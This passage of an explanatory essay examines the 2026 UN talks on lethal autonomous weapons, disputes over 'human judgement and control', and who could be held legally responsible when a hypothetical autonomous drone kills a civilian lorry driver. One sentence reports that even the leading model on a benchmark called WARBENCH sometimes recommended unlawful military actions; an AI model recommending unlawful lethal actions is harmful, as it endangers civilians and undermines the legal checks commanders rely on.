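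Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises the report from the talks and lists what the last round of bargaining removed. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons, sets out restrictions on those that can't comply with the law, and states that compliance requires human judgement and control. The final version covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. It omits ethical considerations, any mention of design and development, and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on the changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also describes opposition from both countries and reports that Washington wanted flexibility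 on human judgement.

These cuts matter to engineers because testers can measure whether a drone is reliable and whether its records let investigators trace a decision. A text that requires human judgement but drops such properties removes much of the means of checking whether that requirement is met.

The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would forbid states to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, though states could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

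Taken literally, that phrase requires both judgement and control, in amounts that depend on the situation. A person must evaluate whether an attack would be lawful and be able to make the weapon act on the answer. Limits set before launch might provide enough of both for a twenty-minute search of an empty wood, but a search of farmland with a hospital and a bus route might need an operator who can see each target. The phrase doesn't specify who decides how much judgement and control a situation requires, or what should happen when jamming removes control halfway through a mission.

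States can therefore agree on wording but disagree about which weapons it allows. In a statement recorded in the UN transcripts, Türkiye said it understands the references to control and human judgement as adding nothing to existing IHL, and as not requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. American policy treats "appropriate" as similarly flexible. On either reading, the launcher mission could go ahead if the commander had judged it properly beforehand. The Red Cross would probably still reject it, even though all three could claim to be applying the same phrase.

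### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met again in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Instead, the conference ended in the early hours of 21 November by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly that of a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The states agreed on the verb "elaborate", as an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes, and that wording does not commit them to a treaty.

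Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. The mandate gives grounds for both views. It is the first under this convention to go beyond discussing elements and start drafting an instrument, but it could still end in 2028 with a non-binding text.

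Reports of how many countries want binding rules vary widely, mostly because they count different things. About 30 states have called for a complete preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, puts support for binding rules in November at around 100 states. The Red Cross's figure of 163 counts states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, and voting for a resolution that calls for an instrument commits a government to less than accepting a treaty's terms.

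None of these majorities could decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus and one member can block a decision. Khaama Press lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposal. Activists quoted by the Associated Press put most of the blame on Russia. Türkiye's delegation told the expert group, on the official record, that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. In its published position, the United States doesn't support a ban and prefers national guidelines, but it has also promoted a non-binding declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

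### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a treaty point out that existing law already covers these weapons. A drone that attacks civilians violates the principle of distinction with or without a new treaty. In a 2018 paper, the United States added that automated targeting can help forces hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians, so a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. American officials also say the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A treaty that careful states obeyed and others ignored would put the careful states at a disadvantage, and inspectors would struggle to catch violations because a permitted drone and a forbidden one can differ by a few lines of software.

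Supporters of binding rules reply that existing law doesn't settle the decisive questions of how much doubt is acceptable, how far in advance a commander may judge a strike, and whether a weapon may go on attacking when nobody can stop it. In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed answering some of these by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as launchers. A government could put the same limits in its national policy, but that policy wouldn't bind its enemies, and the government could change it. The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and review it every year illustrates how quickly that could happen.

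The dispute is partly about what a treaty would contain. A treaty that only required context-appropriate judgement would add little, since states would keep interpreting that duty as they do now. Testable conditions, such as a maximum duration, a limit on area or a warhead that disarms itself, would add more. They would also be easier to verify before a weapon enters service, although nobody could be sure that its owner hadn't removed them later. The accuracy argument is much weaker against such conditions than against a ban, because a drone can be just as precise within a two-hour limit.

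The Geneva talks require consensus, which makes those conditions hard to get there. States could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States and Russia have never joined. A similar treaty might discourage the weapons and set a standard for exports, but it would not directly bind Russia or Ukraine, which are both using autonomous drones in their war, unless they joined.

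### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their products. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy that would require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, says the Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to a headline published around 1 October with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), a US appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, though such a ruling wouldn't settle whether the company was right about the weapons.

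The Pentagon has a serious argument that decisions about war belong to a government that voters can remove, and that a force can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object to it. If every supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would get a different version of the law of war with each contract. CSIS similarly wants the military to own its command software, partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives.

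In Anthropic's favour, "any lawful use" rules out very little use of autonomous weapons, because neither IHL nor American policy prohibits them as a category. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and if it thinks the model isn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, it has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that purpose. Even the leading model in *WARBENCH*, one of Anthropic's own, sometimes recommended unlawful actions.

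Neither side's position is a good substitute for a public rule. A contract clause binds only one company, which can drop it in the next negotiation, and the customer can turn to a competitor. The clause's meaning would also depend on the definition of a "fully autonomous" weapon, which, as Tan points out, nobody can agree on. But leaving everything to "lawful use" means relying entirely on a directive that the department can rewrite and partly waive. Congress could set the conditions itself, as the Senate's draft begins to do, so that suppliers don't have to.

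The outcome would matter less for the launcher drone than the publicity suggests. Many engineers could train the drone's small classifier with publicly available software, so no single company could withhold it. A supplier's refusal would have more effect at headquarters, where a large language model might read intelligence reports and suggest which wood to search.

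## Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose the launcher drone has passed every review and stays inside all its limits. Seventy minutes after take-off, with its link jammed, it finds a lorry carrying long steel pipes on a farm track 2 km from the hospital. The classifier identifies the lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.97. No prohibition applies, so the drone dives at the lorry and kills the driver, who is a civilian.

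A civilian's death doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Many lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target hasn't violated the ban on attacking civilians. But the attacker must have done everything feasible to verify the target, so an investigator would look mainly at what people did before take-off.

Suppose the investigator finds a test report, written by the developer's engineers, showing that the classifier raised false alarms for only 0.1 per cent of ordinary vehicles but for 5 per cent of lorries carrying pipes. The officials who approved the weapon and the commander who sent it saw a one-page summary that gave only the first figure. The force could have programmed the drone to take a second look from another side before every strike, but didn't. On these facts the attack was probably unlawful, because the force left out a feasible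 check, but it is much harder to say who is guilty.

### The state

A claim against the state requires the least proof. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches one of its obligations. The first condition is easy to meet because members of the state's armed forces launched the drone, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its forces' members do. For the second, a claimant would have to show that the force neglected a feasible precaution, such as the second look, but not which person was careless or that anyone was guilty of a crime.

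A 2004 ruling shows that a state can be liable for a strike even when a computer may have been at fault. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft bombed a neighbourhood around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele and killed dozens of civilians. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission wasn't convinced that Eritrea had targeted civilians, since Eritrea had good reason to attack the city's airport. Someone might have loaded the same wrong data into two aircraft's targeting computers, or a pilot might have released his bombs too early. The commission didn't need to decide what had gone wrong, because it held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions.

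Governments accept that the same principle covers autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the Geneva experts' 2022 report, which affirms that states are responsible for all their internationally wrongful acts, including those that may involve these weapons.

Enforcement is the weak point. The commission could rule on Mekele only because Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to create it when they made peace. Without such an agreement, the driver's family would depend on their own government to press the claim, and there might be no court with the power to hear it.

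### What the commander knew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

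Because the commander meant to destroy a launcher, a prosecutor seeking a conviction would have to prove that the commander knew the drone would hit a civilian vehicle. In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges ruled that knowing a result "will occur" means being virtually certain of it. If the planners expected ten launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the commander could have worked out from the summary that about one alarm in eight would be false. That may be too many for a careful attacker, but it is far from virtual certainty.

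If the commander sends 50 such drones over a campaign and each makes one strike, the chance that at least one hits a vehicle that isn't a launcher is 1 − (7/8)⁵⁰, or 99.9 per cent. A court would probably reject the argument that this virtual certainty makes the commander guilty. Expecting mistakes isn't the same as directing an attack at a civilian, and if it were, any officer who fires thousands of shells knowing that a few will go astray would also be guilty.

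### The dispute over recklessness

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A commander who had read the full test report and sent the drone into farmland anyway might well be reckless. Whether that would be enough for a conviction depends on the court.

Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court accepted a form of recklessness in the Lubanga case, where the accused foresees a result and reconciles himself to it. Two years later another chamber rejected that reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president, and later rulings have followed the stricter view.

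Some scholars think the opening words of Article 30, which allow for other standards, leave room for recklessness in war crimes. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of the crime in question, which uses the word "intentionally". An officer could therefore be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test but not under the ICC's.

In the example, even the lower standard, recklessness, is difficult to meet because it requires awareness of the risk, and the commander never saw the figure for pipe lorries. The engineers knew the figure but did not launch the strike.

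### Why command responsibility fits badly

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to offer a way around this problem. It makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, and a prosecutor could argue that a commander should have asked for the full report.

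But Article 28 concerns crimes that other people commit. The drone can't form an intention, so it committed no crime by destroying the lorry, and the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Reading "forces" to include machines wouldn't help, because the drone would still lack intention. The duty to punish makes no sense for a drone either, because a commander can ground it or delete its software but can't hand it over for trial.

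The article would apply if one of the commander's subordinates had committed a crime. Suppose a technician deliberately widened the target profile to cover all lorries, and the commander ignored signs of it. The drone would then be the technician's weapon, and the commander could be liable under the article.

Responsibility is also hard to judge when software only recommends targets. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Because the commander personally authorises the strike, they can be liable even if no subordinate committed a crime. But they must answer for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", and published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define the standard for judging the decision to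 strike.

### The operator, the officials and the developer

The operator who loaded the mission and pressed "launch" could do nothing after jamming began, so a prosecutor would have to find an earlier fault, such as knowingly loading the wrong target profile. If the link had worked and the operator had a veto, the prosecutor would ask whether the operator recognised a civilian lorry on the screen and let the strike go ahead.

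The officials who approved the drone are further from criminal liability. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The officials approved a weapon for destroying launchers, so they had no such purpose. Nobody else seems to have committed a crime that they could have assisted, either.

The engineers knew the most about the fault, but the same requirement protects them. If the company hid the figure from its customer to win the contract, fraud would be easier to prove than a war crime. National law also has offences with lower thresholds. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect, though it mostly covers people in uniform.

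| Candidate | What someone would have to prove | Likely result for the pipe lorry |
|---|---|---|
| State | The force neglected a feasible precaution | Responsible, if a court or commission can hear the claim |
| Commander | Intent and near-certain knowledge at the ICC; recklessness in some other courts | No war crime; perhaps military discipline for not asking |
| Operator | A deliberate wrong act before launch, or a knowing failure to veto | Nothing to answer for |
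| Approving officials | Purposeful help with somebody's crime | No war crime; criticism for accepting a summary |
| Developer | The same, or deceit about the test results | Fraud, if the company hid the figure |

### Suing for compensation

If the force is American, the driver's family might try to sue the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people claim damages for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. Either exclusion would probably end the case. The family couldn't avoid the foreign-country exclusion by arguing that officials in Washington were negligent, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, wherever the negligence took place.

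The developer has a separate defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about an escape hatch on a Marine helicopter, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that it alone knew about. The developer would therefore be in a strong position if it had disclosed the pipe problem, but would lose the defence if it had hidden it. It's unclear how the first two conditions apply to a learned classifier. If the contract only set a maximum error rate, the family could argue that the government had approved a test score rather than a design.

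The closest precedent is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a case about a computerised weapon. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, reasoning that American forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to people they direct force against, even by mistake. Other courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning protects contractors.

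The United States eventually paid the families in a 1996 settlement with Iran, but did not accept legal liability. American forces can also make condolence payments after a strike. Nobody has a right to one, so the force that killed the driver would decide whether his children received anything.

### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay compensation for serious violations of IHL, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. An autonomous weapon may do something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured people whom nobody had meant to harm and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, grew to cover such injuries. She calls the violations that make a state liable "war torts", a category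 that would exist alongside war crimes.

Under that version, the family would still have to prove a violation. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, so the family wouldn't have to prove that the force's mistake was unreasonable.

Liability without fault would also give governments a reason to buy better software. Suppose a state must pay $1 million for each civilian vehicle its drones destroy, whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. If one strike in eight destroys a civilian vehicle by mistake, 100 strikes cost an average of $12.5 million in compensation. At one in 25, they cost $4 million, so a classifier that achieves the lower rate is worth up to $8.5 million more to the state.

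A rich state might treat compensation payments as a price for killing civilians. That risk is a good reason to keep criminal law as well, but a weak objection to compensation, since states often pay nothing now. The bigger obstacle is political, because states would have to agree to the scheme, and those that use the most autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

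Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than gaps in particular statutes. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does because they control it, and that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns its own rules in use. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to punish the machine because it can't suffer.

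Their arguments can be combined as follows:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a strike only if that person controlled it or could foresee it.
3. When a learned weapon chooses its own target, nobody controls or can foresee the strike.
4. A machine can't be responsible for anything.

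The last three premises imply that nobody can fairly be held responsible. Together with the first premise, this implies that using such a weapon is wrong.

Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning during use. The launcher drone's classifier doesn't change after launch, so engineers can measure how it behaves. That makes the third premise harder to defend for this drone, although nobody can list every vehicle it will misclassify.

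### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is to deny the third premise. The commander couldn't foresee that the drone would hit this lorry, but could foresee that it would sometimes hit one. We blame someone who fires a rifle through a hedge, even though they don't know whom the bullet will hit. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, similarly argues that a true gap would require a machine with something like moral agency, and that today's weapons are still tools that somebody decided to use. But it concedes that blaming that person can seem unfair when the weapon behaves unpredictably.

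The reply works best when the person who launched the weapon knew how risky it was. In the example, the commander knew only a misleading average. The blame then shifts towards whoever removed the pipe figure, who may have been a junior employee trying to fit the summary on one page.

Another reply is to deny the second premise. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which requires someone to accept responsibility before a mission, rests on much the same idea. Armed forces already assign responsibility for ships in a similar way. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was asleep in his cabin when it collided with a container ship. Seven sailors died, and the Navy removed him from command.

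Prosecutors also charged the captain, but later dropped the case. Accepting responsibility can end an officer's career or oblige a ministry to pay compensation, but signing does not create the intent that Article 30 requires. Senior people might also make a junior officer sign. The arrangement is fair only if the person who signs can read the full test reports and refuse the mission, which is roughly what the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires.

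The third reply is that the first premise is false, because accidents with ordinary weapons often go unpunished. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for another building, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, yet few people conclude that gunships are impermissible as such. It punished no one after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

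Sparrow's supporters can answer that in Kunduz there was a crew to question, and that a court could have convicted its members if they had known the building was a hospital. Forces do sometimes punish such errors. In 2023 an Iranian court reportedly sentenced an air-defence commander to 13 years in prison for shooting down a Ukrainian airliner he had mistaken for a cruise missile. In the case of the pipe lorry, nobody made the choice that a court would want to examine. If accidents with ordinary weapons go unpunished too easily, that may be a reason to investigate them better.

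The replies seem strong enough to defeat the claim that no one can ever be responsible for an autonomous strike. But a practical problem remains when the people who decided to attack didn't understand a fault that was known only to others who had no part in the decision. Each person may then fall short of guilt even though the institution as a whole behaved badly. The law of state responsibility handles such cases well, but criminal law handles them badly unless states create new offences, such as launching an autonomous weapon without having read its test results.

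A commander should also be able to plead ignorance only once, provided someone finds out why the first lorry was destroyed. If the commander learns the cause and still deploys the same software, any further death looks like the result of recklessness.

### What records can show

To reconstruct the strike, an investigator would need records from the base and from the drone.

| Record | What it could show about the pipe lorry | Where it is kept |
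|---|---|---|
| Model version and its test reports | Whether engineers had already seen this mistake | Base |
| Target profile, thresholds and orders | Who chose 0.95 and a single look | Base |
| Human approvals | Who signed, when, and what they had read | Base |
| Camera images and position | What was visible, including the driver | Drone |
| Class scores and rule checks | The 0.97, and which conditions passed | Drone |

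Jamming and the explosion can't destroy the first three, because they exist before take-off. The other two need a recorder that the drone drops before its dive. The data is small, with a minute of video at 5 megabits per second taking up less than 40 megabytes. Recovering a recorder that has landed among the enemy is harder.

The Cove's article proposes several practices to improve the record of approvals. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. If the model had recently changed or its training data were suspect, a flag would trigger a review afterwards. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 international conference on military AI similarly recommended that armed forces document how they make decisions when using automated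 weapons, so that others can establish who is accountable.

With the images and the exact model, an investigator could rerun the classifier and should get 0.97 again. The investigator could then erase the pipes from the image. If the score dropped to 0.10, the investigator would know that the high score had depended on the pipes, but not why training made the network treat pipes that way. The network also has no reasons of its own that a court could examine as it would a soldier's.

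The criminal questions are about what the commander, the officials and the engineers knew, and the evidence for that is in emails, briefings and test reports. The limited understanding of the network therefore matters less for establishing guilt than for preventing another unlawful strike.

Records can also provide evidence when witnesses stay silent. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. However, the armed force under investigation usually owns the records. Before launch, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of the model and orders with an outside body. It could still withhold the files, but it couldn't alter them without being caught.

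### What the Geneva text adds

The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had a section on accountability. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible and accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command and maintain effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that might involve violations of IHL.

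In September 2026, during the final week of talks, delegates argued about how much of this to keep. Unofficial speech-recognition transcripts from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that Russia proposed using both "responsible" and "accountable" throughout the main sentence. The United States asked for time to consider whether "accountable" only repeated "responsible" or referred specifically to holding rule-breakers to account. In the case of the pipe lorry, that distinction could determine whether a state owes compensation or an officer faces a court.

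The duty to investigate was more contentious. At another United Nations session, Russia asked to delete it, calling it interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the word "internal" leaves each state free to design its own mechanism. At a later session, Ukraine said this duty already exists in customary law. The chair then shortened the paragraph, and when he presented the revised draft, he said he had reduced it to its essence.

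Delegates also disagreed about the records an investigator would need. Britain explained that "traceable" usually means being able to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested referring only to explainability. Pakistan said it couldn't see how to ensure accountability without traceability, while Israel objected that the standard was unclear. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed traceability and explainability among the elements to preserve, but neither word remained in the text.

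The chair told a later meeting that the final report still includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Human Rights Watch calls the report "significantly watered down".

The principle that machines can't carry responsibility stops a government from blaming the drone. But it doesn't identify the responsible person, and it gives the driver's family no court in which to bring a claim. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in *Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which are responsible for their forces' conduct with or without such control, but it is more plausible for individuals, whose guilt depends on what they knew and could have prevented.

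### Investigations and prosecutions so far

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly known prosecution over a strike by an autonomous weapon, perhaps partly because it is hard to prove how such a strike happened. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November conference.

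The few reported cases are also poor tests of the responsibility gap. If the claim about Bakhmut is true, the drones killed soldiers, whom the law generally allows an enemy to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, where investigators examined recovered modules, the dead were civilians. If the operators sent the drones to a petrol station in a city, a prosecutor could try to prove intent from that choice, whatever object the software selected there. The defence might argue that the station supplied the army, or that the drone that killed the three people had missed its target.

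Piloted drones leave better evidence of intent because somebody watches the video. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder by attacking civilians with drones in Ukraine's Kherson region. Its evidence included footage that showed what the pilots could see. An autonomous drone may leave footage that no pilot saw. The first successful prosecution over an autonomous strike therefore seems more likely to concern someone who sent a drone to a civilian place than someone whose drone mistook a lorry for a launcher.
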